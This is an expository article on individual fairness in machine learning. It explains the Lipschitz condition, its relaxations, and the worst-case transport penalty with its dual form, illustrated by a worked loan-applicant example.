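# Individual fairness as a training penalty: the Lipschitz condition and worst-case transport over pairs of inputs

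## What does it mean to treat similar people similarly, and why not impose it as an exact rule?

Individual fairness is the requirement that an automated decision system give similar outputs to people who are similar in the ways that matter for a task. It is one of two main families of definitions in fair machine learning, a field that grew as banks, employers and courts began to use programs that learn from past records. Here the system is a classifier, a function $h$ that takes a description $x$ of a person as input and returns an output $h(x)$. The output is usually a score between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the person gets the favourable outcome, such as a loan.

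The other family compares groups. Demographic parity requires that each group receive the positive outcome at the same rate. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires that true-positive and false-positive rates be the same in each group. For loans, the classifier must approve the same share of people who would repay in every group, and the same share of people who would default in every group.

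*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes a different definition of fairness because group rates can match while individuals fare badly. A firm that must interview a certain share of minority candidates can achieve parity at the interview stage by choosing weak ones, then cite their failure as grounds for hiring none. Deleting the group label from the data does not help much either, because other features, such as months of browsing history, often encode it.

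### The Lipschitz condition

The alternative needs two distances. The fair metric $d_X(x, x')$ is a task-specific distance between two inputs, small when the two people ought to be treated alike. The output distance $d_Y$ is the distance between two outputs of the classifier, for instance the difference between two scores. The Lipschitz condition ties them together:

$$d_Y\big(h(x), h(x')\big) \le L \, d_X(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

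The number $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. Two people at distance zero must get the same output, and two people close together must get nearly the same one, but the condition barely limits how much the outputs can differ for two people far apart. Fifteen years later, Zhao and Ng (2026) still treat this condition as the canonical formulation in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*.

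Dwork and colleagues set $L$ to 1 and let the classifier randomise, so that its output is a probability distribution over outcomes. The randomness matters. With plain yes-or-no decisions, two applicants on either side of a cut-off get opposite answers however close they are, and the condition fails for that pair. A score between 0 and 1 can change gradually. (The protection covers the score only: a bank that applies a sharp cut-off to the scores afterwards brings the jump back.)

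The training penalty builds on a second way to read the inequality. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) proved in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that the Lipschitz condition holds exactly when, for every distance $r$, moving each input by at most $r$ under the fair metric moves no output by more than $Lr$.

The condition depends on the fair metric, and Dwork and colleagues did not want the company that uses the classifier to choose it. They were motivated by a 2010 newspaper report about an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which a credit card company used to decide which card to show each visitor. They wanted the metric to be public and open to continual revision, and expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. The company could then pursue any commercial aim within the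 limits set by the metric. Under the same metric, one advertiser could look for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit. But somebody has to supply the metric, which Dwork and colleagues called one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Hardt and colleagues saw avoiding this difficulty as an advantage of their own criterion. Later work tries to learn the metric from data or human judgements.

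### An example with applicants

A small invented case makes the definition concrete. Each applicant has a qualification $q$ between 0 and 10 and a name group $s$, which is 1 or 0 according to what the name suggests about the person's background. Half the population is group A, with $s = 1$ and $q$ spread uniformly from 4 to 8. The other half is group B, with $s = 0$ and $q$ spread uniformly from 2 to 6. The fair metric is

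$$d_X = |q - q'| + 0.1\,|s - s'|,$$

so a change of name alone moves an applicant by 0.1, as much as a tenth of a point of qualification. The biased classifier gives the score $h = 0.05q + 0.2s$. It rewards qualification and adds a flat bonus of 0.2 for a group A name.

| Pair of applicants | Fair distance | Difference in score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both group A, $q = 5$ and $q = 6$ | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
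| Group A and group B, both $q = 5$ | 0.1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Group A with $q = 6$, group B with $q = 5$ | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Group A with $q = 4$, group B with $q = 6$ | 2.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The Lipschitz constant of this score is the largest ratio that any pair can reach. It is 2, and the pair in the second row reaches it. If two applicants have different names, their scores differ by at most $0.05|q - q'| + 0.2$, which never exceeds $2(|q - q'| + 0.1)$. These two expressions are equal only when the qualifications are equal, so changing only the name exposes the bias most clearly. Without the bonus, $h = 0.05q$ and the constant falls to 0.05.

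In the last row of the table, the group A applicant is less qualified by two points but still gets the higher score (0.4 against 0.3). The ratio is tiny because the fair metric places the two applicants far apart. The Lipschitz condition limits how much outputs may differ between similar people, but it does not check that the better applicant ranks higher. It detects this injustice only through the nearby pair in the second row.

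The size of $L$ also matters. When $L = 1$, the biased score fails and the score without the bonus passes easily, but when $L = 2$, both pass. Taturyan and colleagues' definition requires only some finite constant, so it admits both. On a finite data set, the constant can be measured directly as the largest ratio over all pairs. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) does this and calls the model fair if the ratio is at most 1.

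### The exact rule as a linear program

For a fixed list of people, the condition can be an exact constraint. Dwork and colleagues wrote the task as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear, so that standard software solves it efficiently. The unknowns are the distributions $\mu_x$ over outcomes, one for each person $x$ on the list $V$. With $\ell(x, a)$ for the loss that the company suffers when person $x$ gets outcome $a$, the program is

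$$\min_{\{\mu_x\}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim V}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu_x}\, \ell(x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\mu_x, \mu_y) \le d_X(x, y) \;\; \text{for all } x, y \in V.$$

If there are two outcomes, each person $x$ adds one unknown, the probability $p_x$ of approval. Each pair of people adds the constraint $|p_x - p_y| \le d_X(x, y)$, which is equivalent to two linear inequalities.

Suppose a lender gains 1 by approving one applicant and loses 0.5 by approving another, and the two differ only in name. Without a fairness constraint, the lender would approve the first and reject the second. If the constraint requires their approval probabilities to be within 0.1 of each other, the lender does best by approving the first for certain and the second with probability 0.9, for an expected gain of 0.55. If the lender would lose 2 by approving the second applicant instead, the best probabilities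 are 0.1 and 0. The optimization problem always has a solution, since giving everyone the same approval probability satisfies every constraint. Fairness alone is therefore easy to satisfy, and the difficulty is combining it with useful predictions.

Dwork and colleagues considered two choices for the distance $D$ between distributions. The statistical distance, which for two outcomes is just $|p_x - p_y|$, works when the fair metric runs from near 0 for similar people to near 1 for dissimilar ones. The other choice limits the ratio of probabilities. At a fair distance of 0.1, no outcome may be more than $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, times as likely for one person as for the other. This is far stricter for rare outcomes, since probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 differ by only 0.04 but one is five times the other. Both choices give linear programs whose size grows polynomially with the number of people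 and outcomes.

Even polynomial growth produces a large number of constraints. A list of 10,000 people contains $10{,}000 \times 9{,}999 / 2$ pairs, or about 50 million, each with its own constraint. A list of a million people contains about 500 billion pairs.

### Why the rule does not carry over to a learned classifier

A bigger problem than the linear program's size is that it returns a table with one entry for each person on the list, whereas a bank needs a function that gives an output for people who have not applied yet. Dwork and colleagues define $V$ as the set of real individuals, and they note that extending the classifier from a sample of $V$ to everyone else is an additional challenge.

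For the table itself, an extension does exist. If every newcomer has somebody on the list within distance $\varepsilon$, one can give the newcomer the nearest person's distribution, and Dwork and colleagues showed that the constraint then loosens by at most $2\varepsilon$. A classical result, the McShane–Whitney theorem, does better: a score that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on a sample extends to any new point without raising the constant. One formula that achieves this is

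$$h(x) = \min_i \big\{ h(x_i) + L\, d_X(x, x_i) \big\},$$

where the $x_i$ are the people in the sample. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (2011) builds a whole prediction method on the theorem. But the resulting predictor works by looking up distances to people in the sample. A neural network, the kind of classifier that most of this literature wants to make fair, is a different function with its own behaviour between the sample points, and meeting the condition on the sample does not bind it anywhere else.

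A sample may also fail to reveal a violation. Suppose we alter the applicant score without the name bonus so that group B applicants with $q$ between 5.000 and 5.001 get zero. They make up one person in 8,000. A random sample of 1,000 people has about an 88 per cent chance of containing none of them, and on such a sample the altered classifier shows no violations. If the interval shrinks to the single point $q = 5$, the probability of drawing such a person is exactly zero. The classifier still violates the condition there for every finite $L$, because applicants arbitrarily close by score about 0.25, but no amount of data will show it. Yurochkin and Sun (2020) raised this statistical objection to the original definition in *SENSEI*, the paper that introduced the transport penalty, arguing that violations on sets of probability zero are in general impossible to detect.

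The exact rule applies with equal force to every conceivable input, including inputs that will never occur, where a violation does no harm. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) gives the example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. In the applicant case, nobody has a qualification below 2 or above 8, but the rule constrains the score over the full range from 0 to 10, including for group B names at $q = 9$. A flexible classifier may have to give up accuracy on real applicants to satisfy the rule on imaginary ones, and formal proofs that cover the entire input space are slow to compute even for very small networks.

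Requiring exact fairness can also make learning computationally hard. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, constructed a task that is trivial without fairness, in which inputs are strings of plus and minus ones and the correct label is the first entry. They then defined two metrics. Under the first, all inputs lie at distance 1 from each other, so the metric imposes no real constraint and the obvious classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly fair. Under the second, each input has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label, so any fair classifier must treat the two alike and gets half of all cases wrong. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, the minimal assumption of modern cryptography), no efficient algorithm can tell the two metrics apart, even with a full description of the metric.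 An efficient learner that must never be unfair therefore has to treat either metric as if it were the second, and its error approaches one half even where a perfect classifier exists. Rothblum and Yona concede that the metrics are contrived. Their result rules out an efficient method that works for every metric, but exact fairness may still be feasible for the metrics people would actually use.

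Narrower rules can be enforced exactly. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) requires only that changing a person's sensitive attribute, with everything else fixed, leave the decision unchanged. Ordinary training does not guarantee even this. Zhang and Sun cite an earlier verification study of 25 classifiers in which 19 failed the test, 6 remained undecided and none passed. Their method starts from a network that a verifier has proved fair and updates it in ways that preserve the property, so the guarantee holds for all inputs. The guarantee is limited, however, because a classifier that never receives the sensitive attribute satisfies the rule automatically, and Dwork and colleagues had already explained why that is not enough when other features encode the attribute.

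### Two ways to relax the rule

If exactness is the problem, the rule can be relaxed. The two best-known relaxations, both from 2018, give up different parts of the exact requirement.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, consider the realistic case in which nobody can write the metric down. A panel of experts rates the similarity of a limited number of randomly drawn pairs, and the algorithm learns nothing else about the metric. Suppose the condition is relaxed by a small slack $\tau$, to $|h(x) - h(x')| \le d_X(x, x') + \tau$. Even then, no sampling method can guarantee it for every pair without giving everyone the same output, because an arbitrary metric may put any unrated pair at distance zero.

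Their substitute, metric multifairness, compares averages. One fixes a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of sets of pairs and requires, for each set $S$ in it,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim S}\,|h(x) - h(x')| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim S}\, d_X(x, x') + \tau.$$

If every set contains at least a share $\gamma$ of all pairs, the number of rated pairs needed grows roughly as $\log|\mathcal{C}| / (\gamma\tau^2)$. Because of the logarithm, even very large collections are practical. This logarithmic dependence is also close to the best possible. Kim and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\log|\mathcal{C}|$ rated pairs, an algorithm that keeps the guarantee makes predictions hardly better than it could with no ratings.

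The strength of this protection depends on how fine the sets are, as the applicant example shows. Let $S$ be all pairs with one applicant from each group. Their average fair distance is about 2.27 and their average difference in score is 0.3, so the biased classifier passes easily. Now let $S$ contain only the cross-group pairs whose qualifications differ by at most 0.05. The average distance drops to 0.125 while the average difference in score is still near 0.2, so the classifier fails for any slack below 0.075. However, the finer set holds only about 0.6 per cent of all random pairs, so testing it takes many more ratings, and someone has to think of including it in the first place.

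Rothblum and Yona assumed instead that the metric is fully known and relaxed the words "for all". A classifier is $(\alpha, \gamma)$-approximately metric-fair if

$$\Pr_{x, x'}\big[\,|h(x) - h(x')| > d_X(x, x') + \gamma\,\big] \le \alpha$$

for two people drawn at random from the population. (Here $\gamma$ is a slack, unrelated to the share in the previous definition.) This version does carry over from a sample. For any class of classifiers of limited complexity, a large enough sample ensures with high probability that a classifier which is approximately fair on the sample is almost as fair on the population. Under this definition the learning task that defeated exact fairness becomes tractable again.

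The relaxed guarantee no longer covers any single individual. Rothblum and Yona state it in terms of groups instead. If $\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \ge \alpha$, then at most a share $\alpha_1$ of the population suffers a violation against more than a share $\alpha_2$ of other people. The applicant example gives a reason for caution even when $\alpha$ is small. With $L = 1$ and no slack, the biased score violates the condition only between applicants of different groups whose qualifications differ by less than about 0.1, which is about 1.3 per cent of random pairs. Yet everybody with a qualification between 4 and 6, half the population, is party to some of these violations, each person against roughly 2.5 per cent of the others. With a slack of 0.1 the violations vanish, and a classifier that gives every group A applicant a bonus worth four points of qualification counts as perfectly fair. Two random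 people are rarely similar, so a count over random pairs consists mostly of pairs to which the condition hardly applies.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Rothblum and Yona took one further step for technical reasons. Counting violations as present or absent makes the optimisation non-convex, and no efficient general method is known for it. They therefore replaced the count by the amount of each violation,

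$$\max\big(0,\; |h(x) - h(x')| - d_X(x, x')\big),$$

which is convex for linear predictors and lets an optimiser make gradual progress. They still used it as a constraint, with a fixed ceiling on the total, because they regarded fairness as a hard requirement that a developer may not trade for accuracy. Dwork and colleagues thought the same, and for a regulator who wants a promise without exceptions it is the natural view.

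The case against it is practical. As Zhao and Ng observe, when a constraint applies to every relevant pair, a handful of difficult comparisons can force large changes in the whole predictor. Once unfairness is an amount, a developer can instead add it to the quantity that training minimises. Yurochkin and Sun do this with the objective

$$\text{average prediction loss} + \rho\, R(h),$$

where $R(h)$ measures how unfair the classifier is and the penalty weight $\rho$ sets how much that counts. At $\rho = 0$ this is ordinary training, and a classifier fitted to past decisions that favoured group A names will learn the bonus of 0.2 along with everything else. A larger $\rho$ makes the bonus more expensive to keep, and the developer can try several values and look at the accuracy each one costs. Much then depends on the choice of $R$. The average violation over random pairs is only about 0.0006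 for the biased score, so a penalty of that kind would need an enormous weight before it did anything about the names.

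## How does worst-case transport over pairs of inputs measure unfairness?

The transport penalty generalises the correspondence study, a type of experiment in economics. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They usually sent four per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly chose one résumé to carry a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the 2,435 résumés with white names and 6.45 per cent of the 2,435 with African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap can be attributed to the names. A white name raised the chance of a callback about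 as much as eight more years of experience did.

Yurochkin and Sun read this study as one fixed way of moving inputs. Let $X$ be a résumé, let $h(X)$ be 1 if it gets a callback and 0 if not, and let $T$ be the map that swaps the name for one from the other group and leaves everything else alone. Discrimination is then

$$\Pr\{h(X) \ne h(T(X))\},$$

the share of résumés for which the answer flips when the name changes.

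This share can be larger than the difference between the callback rates, although Yurochkin and Sun equate the two. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the difference, but they all count towards the share. Given the two callback rates, the share could be anywhere from 3.2 per cent, if every flip favours the white name, to 16.1 per cent, if no résumé would succeed under both names. The study cannot narrow this range because no employer saw the same résumé twice. About 8.4 per cent of advertisers called back more white names than African-American ones, and 3.5 per cent did the reverse, which suggests flips in both directions, although the résumés also differed. For a classifier, an auditor can measure the share directly by running the classifier on both versions of every résumé.

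A fixed map tests only the changes that somebody thought of, and it applies them to everybody alike. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the callback gap was 2.3 percentage points among the weaker résumés and 4.1 among the stronger ones. If an auditor may change the names on only half the résumés, choosing that half at random shifts the overall callback rate by about 1.6 points, while choosing the stronger half shifts it by about 2.0. Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned postal addresses at random and found that a wealthier neighbourhood brought more callbacks, so an auditor who considers addresses irrelevant to the job could do more damage by changing both. The transport penalty replaces the fixed map with a search for the most damaging way to move the whole population. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*,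 had already described the limit on such a search as a "moving budget" that an auditor uses to uncover discrepancies.

### The definition

Let $P_X$ be the distribution of inputs in the real population. Yurochkin and Sun define the transport penalty as

$$R(h) = \sup_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\big[d_Y(h(X), h(X'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\big[d_X(X, X')\big] \le \varepsilon, \quad \Pi(\cdot, \mathcal{X}) = P_X .$$

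Here $\Pi$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution over pairs of a person $X$ and a counterpart $X'$, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs. For a finite population, the plan can be pictured as a table with a row for each real person and a column for each possible input. Each entry is the share of the population that the adversary moves from that person to that input. The adversary maximises the average output distance over these pairs, and "sup" (supremum) is the largest value that any permitted plan reaches or approaches.

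The constraint with $\varepsilon$ is the input-space budget. It limits the average distance moved under the fair metric, so the adversary can leave most people where they are and use the whole budget on a few. The other constraint requires each row of $\Pi$ to add up to that person's share of the real population, which fixes the first marginal of $\Pi$ but leaves the column totals free.

The row weights are fixed because an adversary who could choose them would put all the weight on the worst-treated person, however rare, and the measure would no longer describe the population. The columns need not match the real population, since that requirement would make many comparisons impossible. In the applicant example, a group A applicant with $q = 7$ has no equal in group B, where qualifications stop at 6, so the adversary must be able to invent one.

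Because the adversary can invent counterparts, it can also find flaws that a comparison of real people would miss. The altered version of $h = 0.05q$ gives zero to group B applicants with $q$ between 5.000 and 5.001, and a sample of 1,000 usually has nobody in that gap. The adversary can still move applicants with $q$ near 5 into it, where their score falls from about 0.25 to zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it can do this to about a fifth of the population, which raises the penalty from 0.0025 to about 0.05. Yurochkin and colleagues make the same point about their auditor, who can reach regions of the input space that the audit data do not cover. The adversary in the definition searches perfectly, but a real search algorithm could easily miss so narrow a gap. Absurd inputs such as the three-year-old billionaire can still serve as counterparts, but their distance from a real applicant counts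 toward the limit $\varepsilon$.

The definition needs pairs because a comparison of whole populations can overlook unfair treatment. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field's standard problems, in which an adversary chooses a new population and its gain or loss depends only on the resulting population. Suppose the adversary swaps the names of all applicants with qualifications between 4 and 6, who make up half of all applicants. The two groups are equally common in that range, so the swap leaves the population unchanged. Yet the biased classifier's score changes by 0.2 for each of these applicants. Only a measure that compares each applicant before and after the swap can detect this.

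The penalty $R(h)$ depends only on the classifier and the distribution of inputs, not on labels such as whether an applicant repaid a loan. A bank can therefore compute it on applicants it turned down, whose repayment it never observed. A constant score has a penalty of zero, so accuracy has to come from the other term of the training objective. In the earlier method of Yurochkin and colleagues, the adversary increased the prediction loss, and an infinite transport cost prevented it from changing anyone's label, so a classifier could fail the test merely by being inaccurate.

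Yurochkin and Sun call a classifier $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-distributionally individually fair if $R(h) \le \delta$, that is, if no plan within the budget $\varepsilon$ produces an average output distance above the tolerance $\delta$. Wicker and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity. Their adversary first shifts the population within a budget, and their measure then averages the largest output change within a fixed distance of each person in the shifted population.

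### Moving people whole or in parts

A simpler version of the penalty replaces the plan by a map $T$ that sends each person to a single counterpart, as in the hiring study:

$$\sup_{T}\; \mathbb{E}\big[d_Y(h(X), h(T(X)))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[d_X(X, T(X))\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

A transport plan, unlike a map, can split a person's mass between several counterparts, as if the adversary chose the counterpart at random. This matters when the distance still allowed is too small to move a whole person. With three applicants, the biased classifier and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the total distance allowed is 0.15. Changing one name uses 0.1 and moves the score by 0.2. The remaining 0.05 is too little to change a second name, so a map can only use it for a small change of qualification, which adds 0.0025. The average output distance is then $0.2025/3 = 0.0675$. A transport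 plan can change the second name with probability one half, which raises the average to $0.3/3 = 0.1$.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, showed that with $N$ data points a worst-case distribution, where one exists, can be chosen with at most $N + 1$ points. The adversary moves each person's whole mass to one place, except for at most one person, whose mass is split between two. They treated a loss that depends only on the destination, but the same bound holds for a loss on pairs if the list of possible counterparts is finite. The problem is then a linear program with $N$ row constraints, one per person, and one budget constraint, so it has an optimal solution with at most $N + 1$ non-zero entries. Each row needs at least one non-zero entry, so at most one row has two.

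For a score between 0 and 1, a map therefore loses at most $1/N$ compared with a plan, which is negligible for a large data set. Plans are still preferable because mixing two of them in any proportion gives another plan, and the average output distance and average cost mix in the same proportion. The next step depends on this property, which maps lack.

### From a budget to a price

This definition is awkward for training because the adversary has one distance budget for all applicants, so whether it should move one applicant depends on whether it could use that distance better on the others. The dual form of the problem removes this dependence by replacing the budget with a penalty $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of distance.

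Start with any plan that respects the budget. The unspent part, $\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}_\Pi[d_X]$, is not negative, so adding $\lambda$ times this amount cannot lower the value:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Pi[d_Y] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\Pi[d_Y] + \lambda\big(\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}_\Pi[d_X]\big) \;=\; \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[d_Y - \lambda d_X\big].$$

The right-hand side can only grow if the adversary may now choose any plan at all, within the budget or not, as long as the first marginal is $P_X$. Hence, for every price,

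$$R(h) \;\le\; \lambda\varepsilon + \sup_{\Pi:\,\Pi(\cdot,\mathcal{X}) = P_X} \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[d_Y - \lambda d_X\big].$$

This inequality is called weak duality. Every nonnegative Lagrange multiplier gives an upper bound on the penalty, and the lowest of these bounds is the most informative.

Strong duality is the claim that the lowest bound is exact. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a short proof. It is also written for a loss that depends only on the destination, but the argument carries over to pairs. For a fixed classifier, let $R(\varepsilon)$ be the penalty at budget $\varepsilon$. If one plan fits a budget $\varepsilon_1$ and another fits $\varepsilon_2$, their equal mixture fits the average budget and achieves the average of their output distances. The function $R(\varepsilon)$ is therefore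 concave, meaning its graph never bends upwards. At any positive budget, some straight line touches the graph and lies on or above it everywhere else. The bound for a multiplier $\lambda$ is the lowest line of slope $\lambda$ that lies on or above the graph, so when $\lambda$ equals the slope of the touching line, the bound equals $R(\varepsilon)$ at that budget. The best multiplier is the rate at which the penalty would increase with a slightly larger budget.

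This argument requires a positive budget, as a counterexample adapted from Zhang and colleagues shows. Suppose all real applicants are identical and get a score of 0, while any other input, however close, gets 1. The adversary achieves 0 with no budget and 1 with any positive budget, but the dual formula gives 1 even at $\varepsilon = 0$. Yurochkin and Sun's proof uses a more general theorem on infinite-dimensional linear programs, where the same requirement appears as Slater's condition, which requires some plan to have a transport cost strictly below the budget. Leaving everybody in place has zero transport cost, so any positive budget satisfies the condition.

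One more step turns the bound into something computable. Once the budget has become a price, nothing links one person's move to another's, and the adversary may as well choose the best counterpart for each person separately:

$$\sup_{\Pi:\,\Pi(\cdot,\mathcal{X}) = P_X} \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[d_Y - \lambda d_X\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_X}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{d_Y(h(X), h(x')) - \lambda\, d_X(X, x')\big\}\Big].$$

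The left side is at most the right, because no plan can give a person a higher value than that person's best counterpart does. It is also at least the right, because the permitted plans include one that sends everyone to their best counterpart, or to one arbitrarily close to the best. This plan is permitted because the second marginal is free. If the column totals were also fixed, two people could need the same counterpart, and no single plan might be able to give everyone their best one.

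Mathematicians call this exchange of supremum and average the interchangeability principle. It requires some regularity for the individual choices to combine into a valid transport plan. Yurochkin and Sun assume that $d_Y - \lambda d_X$ is continuous in both inputs, which is true for the usual neural networks and metrics. Zhang and colleagues proved that the principle is necessary and sufficient for the dual formula, and Kuhn and colleagues note that it holds in very general spaces without the usual continuity assumptions.

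The result is

$$R(h) = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{P_X}\big[r_\lambda(h, X)\big]\Big\}, \qquad r_\lambda(h, X) = \sup_{x'}\big\{d_Y(h(X), h(x')) - \lambda\, d_X(X, x')\big\}.$$

The term $r_\lambda(h, X)$ is the most the adversary can gain by moving one person, where the gain is the distance the output moves minus a penalty for the distance the person moves. It is never negative, because the adversary can leave the person in place.

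Fair metrics often put two different people at distance zero, which a metric in the strict sense does not allow. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, point out that many duality theorems also rule this out. They proved one for worst-case prediction loss that allows it. In their metric, changing a sensitive attribute, together with all the changes in other features that a causal model traces back to that attribute, adds no distance. The dual formula of Zhang and colleagues also holds when different people are at distance zero, because its proof requires only that distances are not negative and that each point is at distance zero from itself.

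The value of the formula for training lies in the expectation. With $n$ training inputs in place of the whole population, it becomes an average of $n$ terms, one for each person, plus $\lambda\varepsilon$. Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient methods, which draw a small batch of examples at each step and treat the average over the batch as an estimate of the average over all the data. The original definition does not fit this scheme, because nobody can tell from a single applicant how much of the shared budget the adversary would spend there. In the dual form, the price carries all the information that one applicant's term needs about the others. The price also enters as a minimisation, so the training algorithm can lower the classifier's objective over the weights of the network and over $\lambda$ together:

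$$\min_{h}\,\inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, h(X)) + \rho\big(\lambda\varepsilon + r_\lambda(h, X)\big)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the label, $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\rho$ is the penalty weight. A badly chosen price makes the classifier look less fair than it is, never more, as long as the search for each counterpart succeeds.

### The applicant example from both sides

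Take the biased classifier $h = 0.05q + 0.2s$, the fair metric $d_X = |q - q'| + 0.1|s - s'|$ and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Changing a name moves the input by 0.1 under $d_X$ and the score by 0.2, so the score moves 2 units per unit of input distance. Changing a qualification moves the score by only 0.05 per unit. The adversary therefore uses the whole budget on names. It can change half of them, since $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, and the average output distance is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$.

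No other transport plan gives a larger average output distance. This classifier has Lipschitz constant 2, so each pair's output distance is at most twice its fair distance. The average output distance is therefore at most twice the average fair distance, or $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$. The same reasoning gives $R(h) \le L\varepsilon$ for any classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant $L$.

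The dual uses the adversary's largest net gain on each applicant, which is the gain from changing the input minus a multiplier $\lambda$ times the distance moved. Changing the name gives a net gain of $0.2 - 0.1\lambda$. Changing the qualification gives a positive net gain only if $\lambda < 0.05$. For $\lambda \geq 0.05$, the largest net gain on every applicant is therefore $\max(0.2 - 0.1\lambda,\, 0)$, which is zero once $\lambda$ reaches 2.

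| Price $\lambda$ | Price times budget | Average profit per applicant | Upper bound on $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

When the multiplier on the transport constraint is zero, the adversary moves every applicant to the opposite end of the scale, and the bound is useless. The bound falls until the multiplier reaches 2, then rises. Its minimum is 0.1, the same value the adversary reached by changing half the names.

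At the optimal multiplier, the net gain from changing a name is exactly zero, so changing or keeping the name is equally good for every applicant. Yurochkin and colleagues describe the worst case as an "unfair map" that sends each person to the counterpart with the largest net gain at that multiplier. Here that rule allows changing every name, which uses twice the budget, or changing none, which reveals no unfairness. The multiplier gives the right value of the penalty but does not determine which half of the applicants to move.

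Without the bonus, the score $h = 0.05q$ has a penalty of $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ at the same budget, so the bonus makes the penalty forty times as large. The transport penalty is far more sensitive to the bonus than the average violation over random pairs is, because the adversary selects pairs with large violations.

### How the penalty relates to the Lipschitz condition

Yurochkin and Sun present their definition as a variant of Dwork and colleagues' definition, since it still compares each person with similar people. It is weaker than the original in two respects and stricter in one.

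The Lipschitz condition protects every person, whereas the penalty is an average. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to a small profession that is far from everyone else under the fair metric. Changing the name shifts the score by 0.5 for these applicants and has no effect for anyone else. For them, the ratio of output distance to fair distance is 5, so the condition fails for any smaller constant. But the adversary can gain at most $0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$ from them. If all others get the score without the bonus, the penalty rises from 0.0025 to about 0.003, which would hardly reveal the problem at a low tolerance.

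The Lipschitz condition also applies at all distances, while the penalty tests the classifier at a single budget. Suppose the score without the bonus has an added step of 0.01 at $q = 5$. No finite constant then satisfies the condition, because the score jumps. The penalty at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ still stays below 0.0125, because the step can add at most 0.01 to anybody's output distance. To recover the original condition, one would have to require $R(h) \le L\varepsilon$ at every budget. If a positive share of the population had counterparts with whom they violate the condition, the adversary could move just those people to their counterparts, and the penalty at the budget needed for that move would exceed $L$ times that budget.

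The Lipschitz condition can also be tested at one scale by finding, for each person, the largest output change within distance $\varepsilon$. The transport penalty is stricter than this test because its budget limits only the average distance. Moving everybody to the counterpart with the largest change respects the budget, so the test's average result can never exceed the transport penalty, but it can be far smaller. With a radius of 0.05, the test never changes a name, because that requires a distance of 0.1. It finds an average change of 0.0025 for the biased classifier, the same as for the score without the bonus, and misses the discrimination completely. The transport adversary leaves half of the applicants in place, moves the other half twice as far as the radius allows, and finds an average change of 0.1.

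## What does the input-space budget control?

Every penalty in the applicant example so far used a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but nothing about the applicants requires that value. As the budget grows, the adversary runs out of damaging moves that use little of it and turns to moves that use more, so the penalty starts to measure something different. For a fixed classifier, let $R(\varepsilon)$ be the transport penalty at budget $\varepsilon$.

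### The shape of the curve

A plan that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so $R(\varepsilon)$ never falls as the budget grows. The curve is also concave, for the reason behind strong duality: the adversary can mix plans. One mixture is especially useful here. Take a plan that achieves $R(\varepsilon)$, or comes as close to it as one likes, carry it out on a random tenth of the people at each input, and leave everybody else in place. This uses a tenth of the distance and produces a tenth of the average output distance. The same works for any fraction $t$ between 0 and 1, so

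$$R(t\varepsilon) \ge t\,R(\varepsilon).$$

Dividing both sides by $t\varepsilon$ shows that the penalty per unit of budget, $R(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, never increases as the budget grows.

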